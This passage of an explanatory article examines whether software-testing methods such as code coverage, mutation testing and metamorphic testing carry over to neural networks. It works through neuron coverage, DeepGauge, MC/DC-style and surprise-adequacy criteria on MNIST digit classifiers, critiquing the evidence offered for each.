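# Do Software-Testing Methods Work on Neural Networks?

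## What does software testing assume, and what changes with a neural network?

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and checking whether it does what it should. Over several decades, software engineers have developed methods for choosing the inputs, judging the results and deciding when they have tested enough. Since 2017, researchers have applied many of these methods to neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. By mid-2019, *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019) had surveyed 144 papers on testing machine-learning systems, 85% of which had appeared since 2016. Researchers still disagree about whether these methods do for a network what they do for ordinary code.

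### Testing an ordinary program

The short program below, adapted from an example in Ammann and Offutt's textbook *Introduction to Software Testing*, should count the zeros in a list of numbers.

```
def count_zeros(numbers):
    count = 0
    for i in range(1, len(numbers)):
        if numbers[i] == 0:
            count = count + 1
    return count
```

The language numbers the positions in a list from 0, so a loop that starts at 1 skips the first item. A test case pairs an input with the result the tester expects. Praphamontripong (2026) gives two examples in *Faults, Errors, Failures*, a set of university course slides. For the list [4, 6, 0], the program correctly returns 1. For [0, 4, 6], it returns 0 when it should return 1. This wrong output is a failure, and the defect that causes it, starting the loop at 1 instead of 0, is a fault.

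The program has the same fault on both runs, but only one gives a wrong output. A tester notices a fault only if the test reaches the faulty line, the line puts the program into a wrong internal state, that state carries through to the output, and the tester looks at the part of the output that is wrong. With [4, 6, 0], the loop starts in the wrong place, but the count is still right.

A test suite is a set of test inputs, each with some way to judge the output, called an oracle. Here the oracle is a person who can count zeros. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues) describes the human as the final source of such judgements when no specification or automatic check will do, which is most of the time in industry, and the work is slow. *Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) calls judging results the "ugliest problem in testing", but notes that a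 crash is always wrong.

Testers also want to know how much of the program they have exercised. A coverage criterion is a rule that lists what a test suite must exercise, so that testers can measure the share exercised. The simplest is statement coverage, the share of statements that at least one test runs. It identifies lines that nobody has tested, but the zero counter shows its limits. The list [4, 6, 0] runs every line and takes the "if" both ways, but misses the fault. The list [0, 4, 6] never reaches the line that adds to the count, so it covers less of the program, yet it finds the fault. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) makes the general point that coverage shows that code ran, not how well anyone checked its behaviour.

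Mutation testing addresses that gap. The tester makes copies of the program, called mutants, each with a small artificial fault, and counts how many the test suite "kills" by distinguishing them from the original. If the zero counter were correct, changing its starting position from 0 to 1 would create one possible mutant. A suite containing only [4, 6, 0] would not kill it, which shows that the suite needs a list with a zero at the front. Petrović and colleagues analysed almost 15 million mutants from six years of work at Google. They found evidence that, for past high-priority faults, mutation testing would have flagged a mutant that the existing tests missed but the tests written for the eventual repair kill. So there is decent evidence that artificial faults are related to real ones in hand-written code.

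Fuzzing means running a program repeatedly on generated inputs, many of them malformed, and watching for crashes or other violations. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) traces the word to a 1990 program that produced streams of random characters. Many later fuzzers also measure code coverage and use it to choose what to try next. Differential testing means giving the same input to several programs that should agree, such as compilers for the same language, and investigating any disagreement.

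Metamorphic testing checks whether a program's outputs relate as they should when the tester changes an input in a known way. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) gives the example of a program that finds the shortest route through a network of two-way roads. Checking that a route is the shortest can be very hard, but the distance from x to y must equal the distance from y to x, so a program that gives two different distances is wrong. The same method works on the zero counter. Reversing a list cannot change how many zeros it has, yet the program returns 1 for [4, 6, 0] and 0 for [0, 6, 4], so the tester can tell that something is wrong without counting the zeros.

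Software-testing methods were developed for programs whose behaviour a programmer wrote down as instructions. Somebody knows, at least roughly, what the right output is. A single failure proves that the program has a fault, and with patience a person can trace the fault to a line of code and change that line.

### A network that reads digits

The example from here on is a digit classifier, a network that takes a picture of a handwritten digit and outputs one of the ten digits. The pictures usually come from MNIST, a public collection of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. The network usually belongs to the LeNet family, which researchers at Bell Laboratories designed to read handwriting and banks used to read cheques. MNIST and LeNet are both small and old, and both are common in research on testing.

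A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. The first layer of the digit classifier holds the 784 pixel values. Each neuron in a later layer multiplies every incoming value $v_h$ by a number of its own, the weight $w_h$, adds up the products, and adds a constant $b$, the bias. An activation function then turns the sum into the neuron's output, its activation. A popular choice simply replaces negative sums with zero:

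$$u = b + \sum_h w_h v_h, \qquad v = \max(0, u)$$

*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) gives a toy network with two inputs and three neurons in the next layer. The neurons have weights (4, 1), (0, −2) and (−1, 1), and all biases are zero. For the input (0, 1), the sums are 1, −2 and 1, so the activations are 1, 0 and 1, which the next layer takes as its input. The digit classifier does the same on a larger scale. Its last layer has ten neurons, one for each digit, and its answer is the digit whose neuron has the largest value.

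The weights come from training. They start as small random numbers. The training program feeds in pictures whose digits people have already labelled, and a loss function measures how far the network's output is from the label. A common loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the right digit. The program then works out, for each weight, which direction of change would lower the loss, and takes a small step that way:

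$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial\, \text{loss}}{\partial w}$$

Here $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The program repeats this step many times on small batches of pictures. Nobody decides what a particular weight should be.

MNIST has 60,000 pictures for training and another 10,000 that developers hold back. People usually report a trained network's held-out accuracy, which is the share of the held-back pictures that it gets right. Good networks score above 99%.

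### Why held-out accuracy is not the whole of testing

The held-out pictures are already a test suite, with human labels for an oracle, and for one purpose they are a very good one. Zhang and colleagues define the correctness of a model $h$ as the probability that it gives the true label $c(x)$ for an input $x$ from the distribution $D$ of future data:

$$E(h) = \Pr_{x \sim D}[h(x) = c(x)]$$

Held-out accuracy estimates this by counting correct answers on examples not used in training. At 99% accuracy on 10,000 pictures, the standard error is about a tenth of a percentage point, which is more precise than most measurements in software engineering.

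The precision holds only if the held-out pictures come from $D$, meaning that they match the operational profile, the distribution of inputs the system receives in use. As Zhang and colleagues note, test data usually fails to represent future data fully. In the older collection from which MNIST was built, the training digits came from employees of the US Census Bureau and the test digits from American high-school students. The makers of MNIST thought this a poor arrangement for machine learning and mixed the two groups. Testing on the mixed set gives a fair estimate for that mixture of writers, but it no longer shows how a network handles writers who differ from those it was trained on, as a cheque reader must. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2022), in *Testing Feedforward Neural Networks Training Programs*, cite work on vision, medical imaging and language in which models with equally strong held-out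 scores behaved quite differently in use.

Accuracy is also an average, so it doesn't show which digits a network misreads. A network with 99% accuracy makes 100 mistakes on the 10,000 pictures. Those mistakes may be spread over all ten digits, or they may all be on sevens, in which case the network misreads about one seven in ten.

Adversarial examples are inputs that somebody has changed slightly, on purpose, so that the network gets them wrong. Huang and colleagues, who credit the discovery to a 2014 paper by Szegedy and co-workers, define them with a distance. If the network and a person read a picture $x$ the same way, an adversarial example is a second picture $\hat{x}$, with $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_p \le d$, that the person still reads as before but the network does not. The limit $d$ keeps the change small, and $p$ determines how to measure it, for instance by the number of pixels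 that differ or by the largest change to any one pixel. In one of their cases, changing a single pixel in a picture of a green traffic light makes a network classify it as red. A network can score very high on a set of unaltered pictures that includes no adversarial examples.

So there is a case for testing neural networks beyond the held-out set, and software engineering offers a range of methods. But neural networks mostly lack the properties that make ordinary programs easy to test.

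### What changes

The code that runs a trained digit classifier is short and repetitive. It multiplies, adds, replaces negatives with zero, and goes on to the next layer. One picture runs nearly all of it, so statement coverage reaches its maximum on the first test and gives the tester no useful information. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (Sekhon, 2019) attributes this to the code holding no information about how the network decides. That information is in the weights. Researchers therefore looked for something else to cover and began with the neurons, though critics doubt that a neuron is much like a line of code.

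There is no full specification either. Nobody can write down which arrangements of 784 grey values count as a seven. If someone could, they would program the rule instead of training a network. The oracle is therefore a person who reads the digit, or a label that a person has already attached, and a newly generated picture has no label. This makes metamorphic testing look attractive, since tilting a digit slightly should not change the answer. The tilt has to be small, however, because a 6 rotated far enough becomes a 9.

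Some errors are expected from a neural network, and this may matter more than anything else on the list. A single wrong count proves that the zero counter has a fault, but a single misread digit proves very little. Ben Braiek and Khomh point out that every model is an imperfect abstraction with some error left over, so a wrong prediction need not mean that the training program has a bug. People misread some handwritten digits too. A tester who finds fifty misread digits may have found a defect, or only examples of the known 1% error rate. Zhang and colleagues compared the two kinds of testing and rated false alarms as rare for ordinary software and prevalent for machine learning. For ordinary software, they listed coverage and mutation score as adequacy criteria, the standards for whether a test suite is sufficient for its purpose, but they listed the criteria for machine learning as "unknown".

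Retraining a neural network on the same code and data gives a different model, because the starting weights are random and the order of the pictures usually is too. The new model has different weights and typically makes somewhat different mistakes. A developer who retrains a digit classifier to repair its sevens may get better sevens and worse fours, and has to test all of it again. Between trainings, the classifier's weights are fixed, so it does the same arithmetic each time it is given the same picture. *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022) says that a trained component can give different outputs for the same input in consecutive runs, which is true of systems that draw their output at random but misleading for a classifier like this one.

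Finally, a failure in a neural network does not lead back to a line of code. The zero counter fails because of one wrong character, but a misread seven results from many weights acting together, and those weights came from the whole training set. Even failures during training are hard to trace. *Software engineering for artificial intelligence and machine learning software* (2020) describes a training run that breaks down because a coding mistake produces wrong gradients, the slopes that determine which way the weights move. Noisy data, a poor choice of model or numerical instability can produce the same symptom. A fault can still mean a defect in the code, the data, the settings or the trained model, but it is often unclear whether any single defect caused a given misread digit.

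### Four things that may be under test

Testing a neural network can mean any of four things, and whether ordinary methods work depends a good deal on which.

The training code is ordinary software, and in principle it can be tested that way, for example by running it on a toy training set. But its faults are unusually easy to miss. Ben Braiek and Khomh report that most bugs in training programs don't cause a crash; the program finishes but produces a worse model. Their tool checks during training whether the learning behaves as it should, and they tried it on programs with planted faults and on 20 real buggy programs. They also fairly criticize most research on testing trained models for assuming that the training code was correct. The software libraries that supply the training routines can have faults too.

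The data can be wrong even when every line of code is right. If the people who labelled the pictures often confused ones with sevens, the network will learn the same confusion, and if the held-out labels have the same flaw, the accuracy figure will not reveal it. Zhang and colleagues list other checks, including whether there is enough data, whether it represents future inputs, and whether anyone has tampered with it.

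The trained model is the function from pictures to digits that the weights define. Most of the methods borrowed from software testing are meant to test this function, and most of the dispute is about it.

The model is one part of a larger system, which in a cheque reader also includes the scanner, the code that finds and crops each digit, and the process for deciding when to pass a cheque to a human clerk. If the cropping code cuts the top bar off a seven, the network will output "1", and improving the network won't help. Ordinary testing works well for these surrounding parts. *An empirical study of testing machine learning in the wild* (2023) describes engineers using unit tests, which check one small piece of code, integration tests, which check pieces working together, and manual tests. Many of the projects it covers rely on only a few kinds of test.

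Hardly anyone proposes to stop using the old methods on the training code and the surrounding system. For the trained model, it is still unclear whether coverage, mutation testing, fuzzing and metamorphic testing measure or find what they are meant to, and what should replace them if they do not.

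## How was code coverage turned into neuron coverage?

Between 2017 and 2019, researchers proposed about a dozen criteria to replace code coverage for neural networks. Some count active neurons or the values neurons take, some track how one neuron affects another, and some measure how far a test input is from the training data.

### Neuron coverage

*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) introduced neuron coverage by analogy with code. A neuron, like a statement in a program, takes earlier results and passes on a result of its own. A neuron whose output is zero has no influence on later layers, so it is a little like a line of code that did not run, although a network has no branches to take or skip.

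A neuron counts as activated when its output exceeds a threshold $t$, which the tester chooses. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons that at least one test input activates:

$$\text{NC}(T, t) = \frac{|\{n \in N : \exists x \in T,\ \text{out}(n, x) > t\}|}{|N|}$$

Here $N$ is the set of neurons, $T$ is the set of test inputs, and $\text{out}(n, x)$ is the output of neuron $n$ for input $x$. The formula in the DeepXplore paper has "for all" ($\forall$) where this one has "there exists" ($\exists$). That version would count only neurons that every test input activates, so adding tests could never raise coverage and would often lower it. It is a misprint, because the paper's description of its experiments uses the phrase "at least one input". *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) gives the correct formula.

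Outputs can have very different sizes in different layers, so a single threshold would be too strict for some layers and too lax for others. Where this happens, Pei and colleagues first scale the outputs. For each input, they take all the outputs in a layer, subtract the smallest, and divide by the difference between the largest and the smallest:

$$\text{scaled}(n, x) = \frac{\text{out}(n, x) - \min}{\max - \min}$$

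The least active neuron in the layer then gets 0 and the most active gets 1. The threshold is 0.75 in the comparison with code coverage described below.

Suppose a layer has four neurons, A to D, and a tester runs three pictures through the network. The table gives invented activations, with the scaled values in brackets.

| Picture | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 (1.00) | 1 (0.25) | 0 (0.00) | 2 (0.50) |
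| 2 | 4 (0.40) | 0 (0.00) | 2.5 (0.25) | 10 (1.00) |
| 3 | 1 (0.20) | 0 (0.00) | 5 (1.00) | 3 (0.60) |

Picture 1 activates A, picture 2 activates D, and picture 3 activates C. None of them activates B, so neuron coverage is 3/4, or 75%. The calculation doesn't use the network's answers or the correct ones, so coverage would be the same if the network had got all three pictures wrong.

Neuron coverage also treats each neuron separately, so it can miss the kind of failure that Pei and colleagues use to motivate it. They imagine a network that tells cars from faces, with one neuron that responds to noses and another that responds to red. A picture of a clown activates both, and the network mistakes the clown for a car. Ordinary tests would probably miss this failure because red noses are rare. But a picture of an ordinary face covers the nose neuron and a picture of a red car covers the red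 one, so a test suite can cover both neurons without including a clown.

### The first evidence for neuron coverage

Pei and colleagues compared neuron coverage with code coverage on fifteen networks, three for each of five tasks. They ran ten randomly chosen test inputs through each network. Every line of Python code ran in all fifteen cases, but neuron coverage was 32.7%, 33.1% and 25.7% on the three digit classifiers, and between 0.3% and 1.5% on three much larger networks that classify photographs.

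This confirms that line coverage is useless for a trained network, but it is much weaker evidence for neuron coverage, because many other measures would also be far from complete after ten inputs. For example, ten inputs would include only a few of the possible grey values at each pixel, but nobody would count those values to judge how well a suite tests the network.

The full MNIST test set covered 57.7% of the neurons in LeNet-1, 76.4% in LeNet-4 and 83.6% in LeNet-5. If each filter (a small pattern detector that slides across the picture) counts as one neuron, as in the paper, these networks have 52, 148 and 268 neurons. On LeNet-1, 22 of the 52 neurons never passed the threshold. So even a large test set can leave neurons uncovered, although the full test set for detecting malicious PDF files reached 100% coverage. These figures don't show whether the uncovered neurons are related to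 failures, or whether any readable digit could activate them.

Coverage figures also depend heavily on the threshold, so they mean little without it. Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, ran the standard MNIST test set on their own LeNet-1. Coverage was 100% at a threshold of 0, 61.9% at 0.2, 31.0% at 0.5 and 23.8% at 0.75.

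Pei and colleagues had more direct evidence that activations reflect what is in a picture. They ran 100 pairs of pictures of the same digit and 100 pairs of different digits through LeNet-5. Each picture activated about 84 of the 268 neurons. Two pictures of the same digit had 74.2 active neurons in common on average, and two pictures of different digits had 45.9. A test suite with all ten digits will therefore tend to cover more neurons than a suite with only sevens. But a tester can already see from the labels which digits are missing. It would be more useful to know which kinds of seven are missing, and the large overlap within a digit suggests that neuron coverage is not very sensitive to that.

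DeepXplore also used neuron coverage as a goal for generating tests. It alters pictures until similar networks disagree about them, and it can try to activate new neurons at the same time. In three runs on MNIST, adding the coverage goal raised neuron coverage by little more than one percentage point. It had a larger effect on what the paper calls diversity, which rose from 237.9 to 283.3 in the first run, while the number of disagreements fell from 871 to 776. The paper measures diversity as the average distance between a generated picture and its original, so the increase shows that the coverage goal led to bigger alterations, not necessarily more varied ones.

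### Finer divisions of a neuron's activity

In *DeepGauge*, Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018) objected to using one threshold for every neuron. Some neurons always have small outputs, so a fixed threshold may make them impossible to cover. Ma and colleagues also objected to scaling outputs separately for each picture. In the example above, neuron A outputs 4 for both pictures but counts as activated only for picture 1, because neuron D is so active on picture 2.

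Instead, they first run the whole training set through the network and record the lowest and highest output of each neuron, $\text{low}_n$ and $\text{high}_n$. They call the range between these the neuron's major function region, and anything outside it the corner-case region.

**k-multisection neuron coverage** divides each neuron's training range into $k$ equal sections and measures the share of all sections that the test inputs reach. If $S_i^n$ is section $i$ of neuron $n$, then

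$$\text{KMNC}(T, k) = \frac{\sum_{n \in N} |\{S_i^n : \exists x \in T,\ \text{out}(n, x) \in S_i^n\}|}{k \times |N|}$$

**Neuron boundary coverage** and **strong neuron activation coverage** deal with the corner cases. Let $U$ be the set of neurons that some test input pushes above $\text{high}_n$, and $L$ the set that some test input pushes below $\text{low}_n$. Then

$$\text{NBC}(T) = \frac{|U| + |L|}{2 \times |N|}, \qquad \text{SNAC}(T) = \frac{|U|}{|N|}$$

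**Top-k neuron coverage** is the share of neurons that are among the $k$ most active in their layer for at least one test input:

$$\text{TKNC}(T, k) = \frac{\left|\bigcup_{x \in T} \bigcup_{i} \text{top}_k(x, i)\right|}{|N|}$$

where $\text{top}_k(x, i)$ is the set of the $k$ most active neurons in layer $i$. Ma and colleagues also count top-k patterns. A pattern is the combination of the most active neurons in every layer for one input, and the measure is the number of different patterns rather than a share.

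Suppose the four neurons above had training outputs ranging from 0 to 12 for A, 0 to 8 for B, 0 to 4 for C and 0 to 16 for D. With $k = 4$, A's sections are each 3 wide, and its outputs of 4, 4 and 1 fall in two of them. B's outputs fall in one section and D's in two. C's outputs of 0 and 2.5 fall in two sections, and its output of 5 is outside the range. In total, 7 of the 16 sections are covered, so k-multisection coverage is about 44%. Only C exceeds its training maximum, so strong neuron activation coverage is 1/4, or 25%. The same three pictures therefore score 75%, 44% and 25% on three criteria.

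Boundary coverage of this layer is 1/8. It could never exceed 1/2, because activations are never negative and so cannot fall below a training minimum of zero. Ma and colleagues suggest this is one reason boundary coverage was usually lower than strong activation coverage in their experiments.

K-multisection coverage has a different limitation. It can compare test suites, but it is almost no help in choosing individual inputs. A single input gives each neuron one value, so it can reach at most one section per neuron. *DeepGini* (2019), a paper on choosing which tests to run first, points out that almost every single test therefore has the same k-multisection coverage. Coverage also depends on the size of the suite. Ma and colleagues used values of $k$ up to 10,000, and with $k$ = 10,000 a suite needs at least 10,000 inputs to reach 100%.

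The evidence for these criteria came from adversarial examples. Ma and colleagues measured coverage on the MNIST test set, then added 10,000 adversarial pictures generated by one attack and measured again. The table shows their results on LeNet-4 for an attack called JSMA, which changes a small number of pixels to push the network towards a chosen wrong answer.

| Criterion | 10,000 original pictures | With 10,000 adversarial pictures added |
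|---|---|---|
| k-multisection coverage (k = 10,000) | 39.7% | 52.3% |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 9.1% | 16.2% |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 13.5% | 27.7% |
| Top-1 neuron coverage | 62.2% | 66.2% |
| Top-1 patterns | 787 | 1,395 |

DeepGauge found that DeepXplore's neuron coverage barely changed when adversarial pictures were added, at all four thresholds tested. It concluded that its own criteria better reflect the difference between ordinary and adversarial inputs, and that higher coverage may mean a better chance of finding defects.

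The experiment doesn't really establish either. Adding pictures can never lower coverage, and here the test suite doubled in size, so the results needed a comparison with adding 10,000 ordinary pictures instead. They don't include one. The effect also varied with the attack. Ma and colleagues describe the Carlini-Wagner attack as arguably the most effective of the four they used, but strong activation coverage on LeNet-4 stayed at 13.5% when they added its pictures.

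On a large network, counting top-k patterns can also be almost the same as counting test inputs. For VGG-19, which classifies photographs, 5,000 test pictures produced 4,999 different patterns. Ma and colleagues themselves warn that higher coverage does not necessarily mean that tests will find new defects, in networks or in ordinary software.

### Criteria modelled on MC/DC

All the criteria so far measure what neurons do, but not how they affect one another. Sun, Huang and colleagues tried to account for these effects in *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) by adapting modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), a demanding form of code coverage that the aviation industry uses for its most critical software.

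In MC/DC, a decision is an expression that is either true or false, and its conditions are its simple true-or-false parts. The tests must show that each condition can change the decision's result on its own. Sun and colleagues give the example "($a > 3$ or $b = 0$) and $c \neq 4$", for which four tests are enough.

| Test | $a > 3$ | $b = 0$ | $c \neq 4$ | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | false | true | false | false |
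| 2 | true | false | true | true |
| 3 | false | false | true | false |
| 4 | false | true | true | true |

Tests 2 and 3 differ only in whether $a > 3$, and the decision changes. It also changes between tests 3 and 4, which differ only in whether $b = 0$, and between tests 1 and 4, which differ only in whether $c \neq 4$.

For a network, Sun and colleagues treat each neuron as a decision and the neurons in the layer before it as its conditions. In place of true and false they use the neuron's sign, which is positive if its weighted sum is zero or more and negative otherwise. Two test inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ give **sign-sign coverage** of a pair of neurons, $i$ in one layer and $j$ in the next, if three things hold:

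- neuron $i$ has a different sign for $x_1$ and $x_2$;
- every other neuron in the same layer as $i$ has the same sign for both inputs;
- neuron $j$ has a different sign for $x_1$ and $x_2$.

The coverage of a test suite is the share of connected pairs, $O$, for which it contains two such inputs:

$$M_{SS}(T) = \frac{|\{(i, j) \in O : \exists x_1, x_2 \in T,\ SS(i, j, x_1, x_2)\}|}{|O|}$$

Their worked example uses the toy network from the previous section, whose first three neurons have weights (4, 1), (0, −2) and (−1, 1). The first neuron in the next layer has weights (2, −7, 1), and all biases are zero.

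| Input | Sums of the three neurons | Activations | Sum of the next-layer neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | 0.4, 0, −0.1 | 0.4, 0, 0 | 0.8 |
| (0, −1) | −1, 2, −1 | 0, 2, 0 | −14 |

The first neuron goes from positive to negative, and the other two keep their signs. The neuron in the next layer also goes from positive to negative, so the two inputs cover the pair.

Sun and colleagues treat this as evidence that the first neuron independently affects the sign of the neuron in the next layer, but the second neuron causes the sign change. If only the first neuron changed, the sum in the next layer would fall from 0.8 to 0, which still counts as positive. The second neuron keeps its sign but goes from 0 to 2, and its weight of −7 brings the sum down to −14. MC/DC avoids this problem because its conditions are true or false, so a condition that keeps its value hasn't changed at all. Sign-sign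 coverage keeps only the signs of the other neurons the same, so their values can still change, and it can credit an effect to the wrong neuron.

The other three criteria in the family also count changes in value. The tester supplies a value function that defines which changes are significant.

- **Value-sign coverage**: no neuron in the earlier layer changes sign, but the value of $i$ changes significantly and $j$ changes sign.
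- **Sign-value coverage**: $i$ alone changes sign in its layer, and $j$ keeps its sign but changes significantly in value.
- **Value-value coverage**: no signs change in the earlier layer or at $j$, but both $i$ and $j$ change significantly in value.

In the experiments, the later neuron's value had to at least double for sign-value coverage and grow at least fivefold for value-value coverage. Sun and colleagues acknowledge they chose these thresholds by experiment, and set no minimum change for the earlier neuron.

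Sign-sign coverage is stricter than neuron coverage with a threshold of zero. A pair is covered only if the later neuron changes sign between two inputs, so that neuron must be positive for one of them. A suite that never activates a particular neuron therefore can't cover any pair in which it is the later neuron. Sign-sign coverage also needs many more tests. A layer of 67 neurons followed by a layer of 22 has 1,474 pairs. To reduce the work, Sun and colleagues tried keeping only the pairs with the ten largest weights into each later neuron, and got comparable results.

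The criteria were tested on ten small networks, each with at least 97% accuracy on MNIST. Once a tester fixes which neurons are on and off, the network's arithmetic is linear, so a standard solver can look for the smallest change to a picture that covers a given pair of neurons. The resulting suites reached between 86.7% and 100% sign-sign coverage, and between 5.8% and 18.9% of the test pairs were adversarial examples. By contrast, a few ordinary test cases were enough to reach high neuron coverage.

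So high sign-sign coverage is achievable on small networks, and the search for it does find failures. It's less clear that it finds them because of the coverage criterion. The solver was already looking for very small changes to pictures, which is also how people look for adversarial examples, and the results table doesn't compare it with a similar search that ignores coverage. The problem is more obvious with the colour pictures in the CIFAR-10 collection. In *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*, the 2019 version of the work, Sun, Huang and colleagues report that an average of 84.36% of the generated tests were adversarial, but for these pictures they used a different search, which takes its starting point from a standard adversarial attack.

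### Surprise adequacy

In *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018) argued that counting neurons throws away too much information. They wanted a measure that scores each input by how much the network's behaviour on it differs from its behaviour on the training data. They thought a good test suite should include inputs ranging from familiar to very unfamiliar.

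The activation trace $\alpha(x)$ is the list of activations that an input $x$ produces in a chosen set of neurons. There are two ways to use this trace to score how surprising $x$ is.

**Likelihood-based surprise adequacy** estimates how common traces like this one are in the training data. It places a smooth bump, $K$, around each training trace and averages the heights of all the bumps at the new trace. The rarer the trace, the lower the average and the higher the surprise:

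$$\text{LSA}(x) = -\log\left(\frac{1}{|A|} \sum_{x_i} K\big(\alpha(x) - \alpha(x_i)\big)\right)$$

Here $A$ is the set of training traces. For a classifier, Kim and colleagues use only the training inputs that the network puts in the same class as $x$.

**Distance-based surprise adequacy** compares two distances. Suppose that the network reads a new picture as a seven. The first step is to find the nearest training trace that the network also reads as a seven, at a distance $\text{dist}_a$. The next is to measure how far that training trace is from the nearest one that the network reads as some other digit, $\text{dist}_b$. The score is the ratio:

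$$\text{DSA}(x) = \frac{\text{dist}_a}{\text{dist}_b}$$

Distances of 2 and 8 give a score of 0.25, which means the picture is a fairly ordinary seven for the network. Distances of 12 and 8 give a score of 1.5, which means the picture is further from the known sevens than those sevens are from another digit. This version works only for networks that sort inputs into classes.

To turn the scores into a coverage criterion, the tester picks an upper limit $U$ and divides the range from 0 to $U$ into $n$ equal buckets. **Surprise coverage** is the share of buckets that contain at least one test input:

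$$\text{SC}(T) = \frac{|\{b_i : \exists x \in T,\ \text{SA}(x) \in b_i\}|}{n}$$

For distance-based surprise on MNIST, Kim and colleagues used 1,000 buckets and an upper limit of 2, so each bucket was 0.002 wide.

Surprise coverage is quite different from structural coverage, as they explain. A program has a finite number of statements, but how surprising an input can be has no natural limit, and a very surprising input may be irrelevant, like a traffic sign shown to an animal classifier. They therefore set an upper limit by hand. For likelihood-based surprise, it was 2,000 on MNIST, 100 on CIFAR-10 and 5 on one of the driving networks. Each input also falls into only one bucket, whereas one run of a program can cover many statements.

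There is better evidence that surprise scores are meaningful than there was for the earlier criteria. On the standard MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets, which contain only ordinary pictures, networks were less accurate on the more surprising ones. Surprise also separated adversarial examples from ordinary pictures well on MNIST. Kim and colleagues measured this separation on a scale where 100% is perfect and 50% is guessing. Distance-based surprise over all neurons scored between 97.0% and 99.4% for five attacks on MNIST, and between 71.7% and 92.8% on CIFAR-10. The choice of layer could affect the result greatly. Likelihood-based surprise in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network scored only 38.0% for the Carlini-Wagner attack, because the adversarial pictures were less surprising than the ordinary ones.

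Adding adversarial pictures to the test set raised surprise coverage, as it did most of DeepGauge's criteria. On MNIST, adding 1,000 pictures from each of the five attacks raised the distance-based version from 46.0% to 72.3%, and neuron coverage from 42.7% to 45.5%. Again, there was no comparison with adding ordinary pictures.

In their most practical experiment, they briefly retrained the network on 100 adversarial pictures and measured its accuracy on all the adversarial pictures. They chose the 100 at random, either from the least surprising quarter of the range or from wider ranges up to the whole of it. According to the paper's abstract, sampling by surprise can improve accuracy "by up to 77.5%", which is a relative gain. In that case, accuracy was 15.60% after retraining on pictures from the least surprising quarter and 27.69% after retraining on pictures from the full range, a difference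 of about 12 percentage points. With likelihood-based surprise on the same network and attack, accuracy was lower with the full range (23.70%) than with the least surprising quarter (25.81%).

The full range gave the best result in 13 of the 23 combinations of network, attack and type of surprise. If the choice among the four ranges made no difference, it would come first in about six. So a wide range of surprise seems to help in choosing pictures for retraining, though not reliably. Choosing pictures for retraining is a different use from judging whether a test suite is good enough.

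Researchers later proposed many more criteria. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes DeepCT and TensorFuzz. DeepCT measures how many combinations of neuron states within a layer the tests reach. TensorFuzz counts an input as new if its activations are far enough from all those already seen. Other criteria follow paths of neurons through the network, and NeuraL Coverage uses the outputs of a whole layer together.

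## Why might the comparison between neurons and code fail?

Programmers measure code coverage because a test cannot reveal a fault in a line that it never runs. Neuron coverage is based on the same reasoning. People who argue for testing methods designed specially for neural networks start from the objection that a neuron is too unlike a line of code for this reasoning to apply.

### One path or many

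Given the list [4, 6, 0], the zero counter follows a single path through its code. It skips the counting line for the 6, runs it for the 0, and returns 1. Huang and colleagues contrast this with a neural network, where each input activates many paths at once, and these together determine the output. If ten neurons are active in each of three successive layers, a single picture activates all 1,000 paths through them.

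A single neuron has less influence than a single variable in a program, which can often determine by itself which branch of an "if" statement runs. Huang and colleagues argue that one neuron usually cannot change a network's pattern of activity on its own, so covering neurons one at a time does not test what the network does.

For example, suppose the last hidden layer of a digit classifier has two neurons, P and Q. The output for "7" is 2P + Q, and the output for "1" is P + 2Q.

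| Picture | P | Q | Output for "7" | Output for "1" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 7 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 1 |

At a threshold of 0.5, each picture activates both neurons. If both pictures show a seven, the second is a failure, but the first has already brought coverage to 100%, so a tester guided by coverage has no reason to try the second. K-multisection coverage could distinguish the pictures if the sections were narrow enough. But *NPC* (2022), which proposes covering paths through a network instead, points out that very fine criteria need a huge number of inputs, while coarse ones miss some of the network's decisions.

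The analogy that introduced neuron coverage has the same weakness. Pei and colleagues compared a network with a program whose fault appears only for one input, the hexadecimal number 0xdeadbeef, which random tests would almost never find. Statement coverage helps because the faulty behaviour has its own lines of code, and a coverage report would show that no test had run them. In their imagined network, which mistakes a clown for a car, no neuron is specific to the clown, so tests could cover every neuron without including the clown.

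Huang and colleagues suggest treating a set of neurons, rather than one neuron, as the counterpart of a variable. A path would then be a sequence of such sets. They also expect help from interpretability, the study of what the parts of a network respond to. If a tester knew that a group of neurons responded to the short bar that some people draw through a seven, and the tests had not covered that group, the tester would know to add pictures of sevens with the bar. Researchers have since built coverage criteria on groups of neurons in several ways.

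Several of these critics, including Huang, Kroening and Sun, also designed the coverage criteria modelled on MC/DC. Those criteria relate neurons to one another, which Sun and colleagues presented as an advantage, so the objection about single neurons applies less directly to them.

In *DeepKnowledge*, Missaoui, Gerasimou and Matragkas (2024) call it inaccurate to compare neurons with statements and layers with execution paths. They are clearly right about layers, since every input passes through all the layers of an ordinary classifier. One of their reasons is that networks are opaque, which is a real difference from code. Their other reason, that networks can have billions of parameters, seems weaker, because size increases the computation needed to measure coverage but doesn't make coverage meaningless.

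### Why covering a part tells a tester anything

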